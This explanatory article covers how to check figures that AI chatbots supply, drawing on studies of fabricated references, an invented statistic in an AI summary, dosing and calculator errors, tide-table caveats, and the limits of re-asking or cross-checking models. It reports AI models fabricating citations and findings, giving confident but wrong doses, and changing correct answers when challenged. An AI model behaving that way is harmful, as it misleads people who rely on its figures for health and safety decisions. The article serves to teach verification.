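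Checking whether the cited source exists is enough to rule out many citations that models produce from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers looked for each title in four indexes of published research and tested whether the identifying number supplied with it led to the same paper.

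| Result | What the researchers found | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | No paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model would not supply a reference | 1.7% |

Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 77.6% of its references verifiable. Ministral 3B, a very small model, did worst, with none verifiable and 98.4% fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

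The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references, a lower rate than for the models overall. Chatbots that can search the web may do better still, if they use it. The passages may also have been unusually difficult, because in 50 of the 69 the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so there was no original paper to name. A model could still give a verifiable answer by naming any real paper with a working identifier.

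Some partial matches would fool a reader who only clicked the link. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. Searching for the title as well as following the link exposes this kind of error. The verifiable references also often contained mistakes. The journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When it was wrong, the model had usually named the correct first author and invented the others. The best model got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses. For someone checking a dose, a wrong co-author is harmless in itself. It matters more whether the paper supports the claim, which Topaz and colleagues did not test.

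A figure attributed to a real document may not appear in it. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change written at workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not measure memory, and 27% appears nowhere in it. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth noticed the errors only because the paper was familiar, and remarks that a precise percentage makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it.

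Even if the source contains the number, it may use it to mean something different. A chatbot that cited the Tylenol label for a daily maximum of 4,000 mg would pass the first two questions and fail the third. Illingworth now finds this kind of error more common than invented references. For example, a summary may turn a correlation into a cause or present a limitation as a finding. The article cites a 2025 comparison of summaries of 100 medical articles, in which those by three AI models were nearly five times as likely as those by experts to contain broad generalisations. Those models are now old, and the rate for current ones may be quite different.

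Illingworth recommends asking the model to quote the exact sentence that supports each number. This gives the reader something to search for, although the model can invent the sentence too. The reader still has to open the document, find the number and read the text around it, including the column heading if it is in a table. Illingworth estimates that checking one figure this way takes about two minutes. A search for "4,000 mg" will miss "4 g", so it helps to try other units before concluding that the number is missing.

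### When official figures mislead

A correct tide prediction can differ from the actual tide because tide tables assume average air pressure and take no account of the day's weather. According to *Meteorological effects on tides*, from New Zealand's official charting agency, LINZ, the sea rises about 1 cm for every hectopascal that the pressure falls below 1,013. At 983 hectopascals, it would be about 30 cm higher than predicted. Pressure alone seldom adds more than that, but strong winds can. In the storm of 1953, high waters on the east coast of Britain and in the Netherlands were 2.4 to 3.0 metres above the predictions, according to the UK Hydrographic Office. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Tides and sea level* notes that the times of high and low water usually change much less than the heights.

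A careful checker reads the weather forecast along with the tide table and keeps a safety margin, which is the distance between a planned value and the value at which harm begins. The margin depends on the place. Suppose a causeway normally floods two hours after low water, and low pressure has raised the sea by 30 cm. If the tide follows a cosine curve, the causeway would flood about six minutes early where the tidal range is 50 feet (about 15 metres), but about 50 minutes early where the range is 2 metres. If the forecast includes a storm surge, the only safe plan is not to cross.

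Official figures also go out of date. Harbour works and shifting seabeds change the tides, so predictions for many years ahead are less reliable than those for next week. The baselines from which tide heights are measured change too. Spatial Source's *Tide gauge vertical reference datum updates* (2026) reports that Western Australia was moving the zero point at nine groups of tide gauges and single stations, so tide heights would look lower in new tables than in old ones although the water had not changed. NOAA is revising the American baseline because sea levels have changed, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* give an average national difference of 0.10 feet (3 cm) as the usual trigger for an update.

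A medicine's label can exist in several versions at once. DailyMed, a public database of American labels, contains the versions that companies have most recently submitted. The National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview* warns that these may differ from the latest approved label in Drugs@FDA and from the label in the medicine's box. The checker should note the date on each document and look up figures that may change as close as possible to when they will be used. If the label in the box differs from the latest approved one, a pharmacist can say which to follow.

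Authorities sometimes disagree. The FDA's *Acetaminophen* page sets a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for people aged 12 and over. The NHS sets the same limit for adults, eight 500 mg tablets, but adds that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need less. The Tylenol directions give a maximum of 3,000 mg. Someone taking Tylenol can resolve the conflict by following its label, because both the FDA and the NHS tell people to follow the label of the product they are taking.

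Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Maciejczyk and colleagues found two different schemes for adjusting the dose of quinapril, a blood-pressure drug, in patients with poor kidney function. The lower dose is not automatically safer, since too little of the drug leaves blood pressure high, so the patient should ask a doctor or pharmacist. A cautious answer is easier to find with tides. If two tables put low water 28 minutes apart, and the causeway is clear for two hours on either side of low water, a walker can cross only during the 3 hours and 32 minutes when both tables show it open.

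Some pages look official but aren't. One, titled *tide tables fort bragg ca*, is on the website of a Brazilian college and reads like the work of an AI model. It cites NOAA, a Coast Guard captain and a sheriff's sergeant, but its many paragraphs about a Californian harbour include no tide times. Another page appears to be a copy of paracetamol advice from NHS inform, Scotland's health information service, at a non-NHS address that contains a date in July 2020. Its limit of eight tablets in 24 hours still matches current NHS advice, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it, but the copy may not be updated if the advice changes.

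A page at a genuine official address can also be fraudulent. Portal and Burton, writing for the security company Infoblox, describe how an attacker took control of web addresses belonging to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in February 2025. Hundreds of pages then appeared there, leading visitors to scams and malicious software, and they ranked higher in search results because of the agency's reputation. Following the menus from the organisation's home page to the figure is safer than clicking on a search result. If the menus don't lead to the page, the checker should confirm the figure in another official document or by phoning the organisation before using it.

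## What does an independent calculator catch, and what does it miss?

A reference check can only partly test a calculated figure, such as a particular child's dose or the time to turn back from an island. Another check is recalculation, which means working the figure out again by a separate route, such as a rough estimate, a check of the units or a full recomputation with a calculator.

### Estimates, units and full recomputation

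An estimate takes a few seconds. In the syrup example, where the exact dose is 4.5 mL, rounding the child's weight from 18 to 20 kg gives 400 mg a day at 20 mg per kilogram. That is two doses of 200 mg, or 5 mL each of a syrup with 40 mg per millilitre. Compared with 5 mL, an answer of 45 mL, caused by a misplaced decimal point, is obviously wrong. An answer of 9 mL, caused by not halving the daily amount, should also raise doubts. But 3.75 mL, the dose for a child of 15 kg, looks acceptable because rounding has already moved the estimate 11% from the exact dose.

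A unit check ignores the numbers and follows the units through each step. Units that appear both above and below a division line cancel, and what remains should be the unit of the answer:

- kg × mg/kg per day = mg per day
- mg per day ÷ doses per day = mg per dose
- mg per dose ÷ mg per mL = mL per dose

If a model doesn't halve the daily amount, it skips the middle line and its result is in milligrams per day, even if the reply labels it a dose. A unit check catches that error without any arithmetic. It also catches a weight in pounds, because pounds don't cancel against kilograms. But if the model writes "40 kg" for a child who weighs 40 pounds, the units cancel and the dose is more than twice what it should be. A unit check also misses arithmetic mistakes, such as 18 × 20 = 306.

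Some formulas have units built into their constants, so nothing cancels. One is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which doctors use to estimate how fast the kidneys clear the waste product creatinine from the blood. For a man, it is:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) work through the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. His estimated creatinine clearance is about 25 mL a minute. Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, which would make the same result about 124. Anyone who types 124 into the formula gets 0.28 mL a minute. A unit check doesn't catch this error, but knowing the usual range does, since 0.28 would mean that the kidneys had almost stopped working.

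A full recomputation uses the exact numbers and a validated calculator, meaning one tested against known correct answers. It catches mistakes in arithmetic and, if the calculator contains the right formula, mistakes in method. Whether it also catches a wrong input depends on where the person gets the numbers. Suppose the model used 30 mg per kilogram instead of the label's 20 and gave a dose of 270 mg. Someone who copies the 30 from the reply into the calculator will get 270 mg again, but someone who takes the 20 from the label will get 180 mg and see the discrepancy.

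| Kind of error | Estimate | Unit check | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Only a large error, and only with a fresh input | No | Only if the person measures or looks up the input again |
| Wrong reference value | Only a large error, and only with a value from elsewhere | No | Only if the value comes from the source of record |
| Wrong formula | If it changes the result a lot | Often | Yes, if the calculator uses the right formula |
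| Wrong arithmetic or unit | Large slips, such as a misplaced decimal point | Wrong units, if the labels on the numbers are true | Yes, if the person enters each number in the right unit |
| Poor applicability | Rarely | No | Only if the calculator has a field for what matters, such as kidney disease |
| Omission | No | Rarely | Only if the calculator cannot run without the missing figure |

### One dose with two errors

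Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, describe an AI reply with two errors, only one of which arithmetic can find. Between July and September 2025, they asked the freely available versions of six AI systems for antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients with kidney failure. Newer models may do better. One patient was a 10 kg two-year-old on continuous dialysis, and the antibiotic was meropenem. The figures below illustrate a calculation and are not dosing advice.

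In one reply, Claude was given a flow through the dialysis machine of 8,000 mL an hour for a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. It correctly converted this to about 1,390 mL an hour for the child's surface area of 0.3 square metres (8,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1.73). Claude then proposed 320–400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion, and gave this as equal to 13–17 mg per kilogram an hour.

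Two divisions are enough to check that:

- 320–400 mg a day ÷ 10 kg = 32–40 mg per kilogram a day
- 32–40 mg per kilogram a day ÷ 24 hours = 1.3–1.7 mg per kilogram an hour

The hourly rate in the reply was therefore ten times too high. Dividing 320–400 by 24 gives 13–17 mg an hour for the whole child, so Claude had apparently left out the division by weight. For a 20 kg child, the same mistake would have made the rate twenty times too high. An estimate would also have revealed the error, because 400 mg shared over 10 kg is only 40 mg per kilogram for the entire day.

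No arithmetic on the reply would have found the other error. Hambrick and colleagues put the dose in the literature at 80–120 mg per kilogram a day, which is 800–1,200 mg for this child. Claude's total of 320–400 mg a day was between about a quarter and a half of that, but it agrees with the reply's 32–40 mg per kilogram, so a calculator would have confirmed it. The reply also didn't show how Claude got from the dialysis flow to the dose, so nobody could check that step. Only a value from outside the reply could reveal the error, and even that value was less firm than a figure on a label. The researchers reached the 80–120 range by consensus, from published studies and their own clinical experience, and they note that experts often recommend a range of doses in such cases.

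A reader who noticed the tenfold mismatch would still have had to choose between two wrong numbers. The hourly rate of 13–17 mg per kilogram would deliver 312–408 mg per kilogram a day, several times the amount in the literature, while the other figure in the same reply was an underdose.

Equations in a reply are weak evidence that the dose is right. In 42 of 108 answers, the six systems used equations for how the body handles a drug, and the researchers judged 40 of the 42 appropriate. ChatGPT used such equations most often, in 83% of its answers, but its doses agreed with the consensus only 50% of the time. OpenEvidence, a system for clinicians that searches medical literature, never used them, and its doses agreed 94% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only three cases and the answers varied widely when the researchers repeated a question.

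### Where AI models fail in medical calculations

MedCalc-Bench, a larger test, separates the steps of a calculation. Its questions about patient notes each require one of 55 medical calculators, such as a formula for kidney function or a score for the severity of liver disease. A model has to find the inputs in the note, supply the formula and do the arithmetic. An answer from an equation counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while a rule-based score has to match exactly.

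In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, an audit published in March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the question so that the model didn't need to know it. This raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy on 1,100 questions from 51.9% to 81.5%. Explicit instructions on how to work through the calculation added only another half a percentage point.

The gain from the formula alone may be even larger than measured, because GLM-4.6V had access to Python and may have used it for some of the arithmetic without being told to, which would have raised its starting score. A related model, GLM-4.7, went from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions.

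Without the formula, the models often got logarithms and powers slightly wrong, took values from the wrong hospital visit or used a different version of the formula from the one the test expected. A liver score called MELD, for example, has several versions, and a model can apply an old one without error, which is the same problem as using an old edition of a tide table. Supplying the formula settles which version to use, but the model still has to find the right visit.

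Krohn-Grimberghe tested how many of the remaining errors a stronger model could avoid by giving GPT-5.2-Thinking the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with both the formula and the extra instructions. With web search and software tools, it solved 140. Its accuracy on the whole set would be 94.7% if it also solved everything that GLM-4.6V got right, which Krohn-Grimberghe assumed but did not test. Of the 58 questions it failed, 29 appeared to have a faulty reference answer or too little information to judge. Counting those as correct would raise that to 97.4%.

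Zhong and colleagues also used a program, rather than the model, to do the arithmetic. In their system, from October 2026, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each of the 55 calculators and wrote a short program to apply them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, then read each patient note and filled in the inputs, and the program calculated the answer. The system got 86.73% of 1,100 questions right, compared with 69.46% when the same small model had to produce the answers itself.

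The system still gave 146 wrong answers with software doing the arithmetic. In 80 of them, Qwen3-8B had misread at least one input. In the other 66, every input was right, and the error came from the program or from how it rounded or presented its answer.

One of the misread cases was a score for the risk of heart trouble in a man with chest pain. The note mentioned diabetes, high blood pressure and atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering medicine. It didn't state that the man had high cholesterol, and Qwen3-8B recorded that he did not. The program therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a score of 4 instead of 5. Recomputing the score from the same inputs would have given 4 again. To catch the error, a person would have had to go back to the note and ask why the man was taking atorvastatin.

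Small error rates on single inputs also add up. Qwen3-8B read 97.47% of inputs correctly, but the calculators need six inputs on average. If errors were independent, about 14% of cases would contain at least one wrong input. Input errors led to a wrong answer in only 7% of cases, presumably because they cluster in the same difficult notes and some don't change the result.

Both studies suggest that someone who uses a chatbot to calculate a dose or a load should take the formula from the source of record, do the arithmetic on a calculator, and focus mostly on the inputs. It helps to ask the chatbot to list every input it used, with its unit, and then compare each one with the scales, the bottle or the map.

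### Errors inside calculators

The 66 failures in which every input was right show why software shouldn't be assumed to be a validated calculator. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write its programs without looking up the rules or testing the results, the programs were right only 74.45% of the time, even with perfect inputs. When GPT-5.5 could consult the rules and correct each program against eight worked examples, the figure rose to 94.91%. A chatbot that writes and runs a program during a conversation may be working more like the first case, using a formula from the model's memory in an untested program.

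Testing did not remove every fault. One program converted doses between steroid medicines by searching for each drug's name in the question. It checked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", and since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. For a hydrocortisone dose of 162.935 mg, it gave 4.89 mg as the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, about 19% below the reference answer of 6.029 mg. A rough estimate would not catch an error that small, and neither would tests that used only other steroids.

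Even the reference answer of 6.029 mg appears slightly inaccurate. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone matches 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375, which would give 6.11 mg. The reference answer is consistent with rounding that ratio to 0.037. The difference of just over 1% is harmless here and within the test's tolerance.

Other faults in MedCalc-Bench's own calculators were more serious. Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 with the original publications, clinical guidelines and a medical calculator website, and found more than 20 errors, including these:

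- The calculator for opioid doses multiplied the strength of a fentanyl patch by 0.13, where current American guidance uses 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour should count as 60 mg of morphine a day, but the calculator would have counted it as about 3 mg.
- A misspelling, "liver_diease", meant that a score for long-term illness gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it.
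- Two digits in the molecular weight of bilirubin, a substance that doctors measure to assess the liver, were the wrong way round (548.66 instead of 584.66), which put a unit conversion out by more than 6%.
- A score for bleeding in the gut gave four points instead of six at the exact boundary between two levels.

Some of the other corrections updated a formula to a newer version, so not every item on the list was a mistake when the makers wrote the code. Krohn-Grimberghe also worked alone and relied heavily on AI models to review the code, so the review could have missed some faults. The software was for a research test, so the count doesn't give an error rate for the calculators that hospitals use. It does show that faults can survive publication at a leading AI conference and wide use by other researchers.

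A user can find some of these faults without reading any code. They can change one input at a time and check whether the result changes. Ticking the box for liver disease would have revealed the fault, because the score would have stayed the same. They can also enter a case with a known answer, such as a worked example from an official guideline, if it uses the same drug and units as the real case. Finally, they can try values just below, at and just above a boundary.

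Calculator errors caused only some of the faults in MedCalc-Bench's original reference answers. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the inputs from each patient note and programs to combine them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro examine each of the 1,047 answers in the test set five times. It judged 279 answers (26.6%) to have clinically important errors in at least four of their five runs. The errors included wrong inputs, wrong formulas and calculations that didn't suit the patient. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, in another the program had counted part of a coma score twice, and a third question called for a high-blood-sugar correction for a patient whose blood sugar was low.

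The 26.6% is an AI model's estimate, with some support from doctors. A physician reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed that all were faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then recalculated the answers without seeing the originals, which put the faulty share at 27.3% or more. The two estimates are close, but they come from the same model and could share its mistakes, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians provided stronger evidence by calculating 50 of the most disputed questions themselves. Their results agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with Gemini's in 37.

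Faulty reference answers produce false alarms. Four leading models of February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points more against the corrected ones, because the test had marked many correct answers as wrong. (Both Krohn-Grimberghe and Zhong and colleagues used a later version of MedCalc-Bench with corrected answers.) So a calculator that disagrees with a chatbot is not necessarily right.

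Calculators can also disagree because experts disagree. For example, there is no universal rule for calculating the largest safe dose of a local anaesthetic. Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, compared a simple rule, which multiplies the patient's weight by a limit per kilogram, with a stricter one. The stricter rule often uses the patient's ideal weight, caps the weight at 70 kg, and reduces the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as being 70 or older, or by 30% for two or more.

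For an imaginary drug with a limit of 3 mg per kilogram, the simple rule allows a 90 kg patient 270 mg. If the patient is 75 years old and tall enough for the 70 kg cap to apply, the stricter rule allows 168 mg. Two calculators that each apply a different rule correctly could therefore differ by 102 mg.

Suppan and colleagues tested AI models in June 2024 that are now long out of date, and their results depended on which rule they used. ChatGPT gave an unsafe dose in nine of ten imaginary cases by the stricter rule, and in four by the simple rule applied to the patient's actual weight. Suppan and colleagues add that most available calculators for these drugs allow excessive doses. That judgement comes from earlier work by members of the same team, who developed a stricter calculator of their own, and it depends on accepting the stricter rule. Before using any calculator, it makes sense to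 find out which rule it applies and who recommends that rule.

### When the calculation is right and the input is wrong

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The pilots used a laptop program to calculate the engine thrust and speeds for take-off, which depend on the aircraft's weight. The flight computer gave the weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and enter 362.9 but typed 262.9, most likely by hitting the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it, according to *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB's) report on the accident.

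The laptop then produced thrust and speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. When the first officer tried to raise the nose at the calculated speed, the aircraft was too slow to fly, and its tail struck the runway. The captain ordered full thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway before lifting off and hit a light and several antennas. The crew climbed away, jettisoned fuel and landed safely. They discovered the wrong weight only while going through the landing paperwork, as the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009) describes.

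Several checks stood between the typing error and the take-off:

| Check | What the pilots had to compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's review of the laptop | The weight in the laptop and the weight in the flight computer | The captain was distracted and missed the error |
| Spoken comparison | The same two weights, read aloud | The pilots left it out |
| Cross-check of the take-off settings | The speeds in the flight computer and those on the paper flight plan | They matched, because both sets came from the laptop |
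| Load sheet check | The weight in the flight computer and the laptop's weight, as copied onto the flight plan | The first officer read out 362.9 although the plan showed 262.9 |
| Final speed check | A speed that the laptop and the flight computer had each calculated from the weight | The captain accepted 265 knots although the laptop's figure was 225 |

Both sets of take-off settings in the cross-check contained the same error. The captain had copied the speeds from the laptop into the flight computer, and the first officer had copied them from the laptop onto the flight plan. Comparing the two copies could reveal a copying mistake but not a wrong weight. Similarly, when someone copies a weight, distance or drug strength from a chatbot's reply into a calculator, the calculation can't reveal that the copied figure is wrong.

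The other checks did compare the wrong weight with independent information, and they failed for different reasons. During the load sheet check, the first officer read 361.9 from the flight computer, then "326.9" from the flight plan, and immediately changed this to 362.9. The first officer also changed the handwritten 2 to a 3, believing that the figure on the plan was a copying slip. This removed the discrepancy from the paper but left the wrong weight in the laptop's calculation. When two figures disagree, it is safer to trace each one to its source before correcting either.

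The final check came closest to exposing the error. It compared two figures for the speed at which the aircraft flies most efficiently with its flaps and wheels up, which depends only on weight and altitude. The flight computer had calculated its figure from the correct weight. The procedure allowed a difference of 2 knots, and the actual difference was 40. The captain hesitated, then answered "yes". Both speeds ended in 5, and the ATSB suggests that the captain may have looked mainly at the last digit, where a small difference would normally appear. The captain may also have been relying on memory instead of a written figure. The independent calculation and a suitable tolerance had made the discrepancy clear, but the check failed because nobody subtracted one speed from the other.

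The pilots' sense of what size the figures should be did not help either. Over the previous two months, the four on board had flown aircraft with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and the same aircraft had weighed 266.5 tonnes at its previous take-off. The captain and first officer told investigators that the take-off figures had become "just numbers". The first officer thought one of the laptop's results looked high, but was distracted before looking into it and expected a later check to catch any mistake.

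Other crews have made errors like the one at Melbourne. The ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* documents 31 accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009 in which crews calculated or entered take-off figures wrongly.

Subtracting the aircraft's weight without fuel from the take-off weight would have revealed the error at once. The loaded aircraft weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, so a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes would have left room for only about 36 tonnes of fuel on a flight of more than 14 hours. It was actually carrying about 135 tonnes. According to the ATSB's report, if pilots had to enter the weight without fuel, the fuel and the total separately, the laptop could check that they added up. Similarly, a walker can add up the distances between the villages on a route and compare the sum with a chatbot's total, as long as the distances come from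 a map and not from the chatbot.

After the accident, Emirates put a second laptop in every cockpit that lacked one and required each pilot to calculate the take-off figures independently. Airbus developed software that compares the speeds pilots enter with limits based on the weight in the flight computer. Two pilots who type the weight separately are unlikely to hit the same wrong key, but if the weight on the load sheet is wrong, both calculations will be wrong too.

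## Can another AI model, or the same one asked again, serve as the check?

Asking an AI model to check a figure takes less effort than finding the official table or redoing the calculation. A user can ask the same model the question again in a new session, ask it to review its answer in the original conversation, or ask a different model.

In all three cases, disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. If one reply gives low tide as 8:00 and another as 9:30, for the same place, day and clock, at least one is wrong. If both give 9:30, they may both be right or may contain the same error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for comparing models on the same practical tasks, also treats agreement as weaker evidence than disagreement, because models share training data and defaults. The system's developers had accepted a faulty translation and noticed the fault only when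 a second model, which they were trying for cost reasons, gave a different result.

### Repeating the question

Hambrick and colleagues, who found the two errors in the meropenem dose, also tested what happens when one person asks the same question again. Each of the six investigators gave one AI system the three cases three times, opening a new browser session each time. The highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by between 0 and 1,000%, so in the worst case one dose was eleven times another.

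| System, July to September 2025 | Matching pairs among three replies (average) | Variation in daily dose (average) | Agreement with the researchers' recommended doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 2.25 | 50% | 94% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.5 | 126% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 263% | 69% |
| Google Gemini | 0.75 | 248% | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 0.5 | 469% | 50% |
| Claude | 0.25 | 108% | 69% |

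Some variation is reasonable. The researchers' own range for meropenem, 80 to 120 mg per kilogram a day, varies by 50% on the same measure. An elevenfold difference is far outside any such range, so anyone who gets one should discard all the replies and look for the figure elsewhere.

The most consistent system was also the most accurate, but the pattern did not hold among the others. Claude repeated a recommendation least often, yet it agreed with the researchers as often as Copilot and Perplexity did. The measure of Claude's variation excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose. The test used one person and three cases per system, so a larger test could easily change the order. The models are also out of date, with ChatGPT running GPT-5 and Gemini running 2.5 Flash.

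Agreement between repeated answers is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because repetition exposes only errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a model makes a random slip on one attempt in ten, it will slip on all three attempts only once in a thousand cases. But if it has learned an outdated dose limit, or keeps finding the tide table for the wrong port, it may well give the same wrong figure every time. ChatGPT's 9:30 low tide and the wrong totals that some agents returned on every attempt at the US Treasury questions could both have been errors of this kind.

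*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a stable answer is wrong. Students on a graduate computer science course put difficult multiple-choice science questions to several models, 50 times each. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall. Consistent answers were still more likely to be right than inconsistent ones, but the link was weak.

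The 48% would not apply to an ordinary question about a dose, because the test questions were very hard and part of the consistency came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of them, which suggests it favoured certain positions in the list. In a smaller test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, 36% of the highly consistent answers were wrong.

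Larger models don't necessarily make fewer errors that repeat on every attempt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models of different sizes, all now old, on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many, or slightly more, that were the same every time.

### Asking the model to review its own answer

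*Certainty robustness* (2026) describes four possible results when a user replies "Are you sure?": the model keeps a right answer, drops a right answer, corrects a wrong one, or repeats a wrong one. A user who doesn't know the true figure cannot tell a correction from a new mistake.

Models often make new mistakes when they reconsider their answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 freely downloadable models answer questions and then reconsider without new information. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on arithmetic problems, and for 9 of 26 on questions of cause and effect. Some models improved a lot, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a small and weak model that corrected 381 arithmetic answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. The larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its yes-or-no answers but made 159 correct ones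 wrong.

Whether a review helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

On the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a review of 1,000 figures with 100 errors would correct 35 errors and introduce about 49. If only 10 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, it would correct three or four errors and introduce about 53. A more accurate model may well introduce fewer errors, but at the same correction rate, it would have to make fewer than about one in 280 right answers wrong to reduce the total number of errors in the second case.

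The wording of the request matters too. Zhang compared five instructions on 11 models, again with yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a different answer spoiled more answers than they corrected. Telling a chatbot that its tide time looks wrong is therefore riskier than asking it to check the time. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that in three small models, the effect of such a challenge depended on how much reasoning the model could do in its reply.

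Self-review works best when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. A solution to such a puzzle is much easier to check than to find. Self-review removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. The benefit was much smaller on expert-level multiple-choice questions, where there was less to test an answer against. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers there but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

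This makes self-review of a plan better suited to checking internal consistency, such as whether the stages of a walk add up to the stated total, or whether five doses of 1,000 mg exceed a daily limit of 4,000 mg. It won't reveal that the limit itself is wrong. A model asked from memory whether low tide is at 9:30 has nothing to check the time against.

### Asking a different model

A different model may have learned from different text and may search different pages, so it seems a more independent check. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

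| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions.

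AI products with different brand names may use the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. When Hambrick and colleagues ran their tests, Copilot and OpenEvidence did not disclose which model they used, so someone who turned from ChatGPT to either one for a second opinion could not have known how different that opinion was.

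Models from 2026 still get some of the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). Every model also missed the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions asked without answer options. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer on these questions. But Chen counted wrong answers whether or not they matched, so a user who compared them might still have noticed a disagreement. A faulty reference answer would also make every model appear wrong.

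Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and converted the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, which are less likely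 with a tide time.

Choosing a second model from another family, such as a Qwen model to check a Llama one, may do little to reduce the share of false claims that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 downloadable models from five families. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of measurement, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods measured each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written reply, so the percentages may not match what a chatbot user would see.

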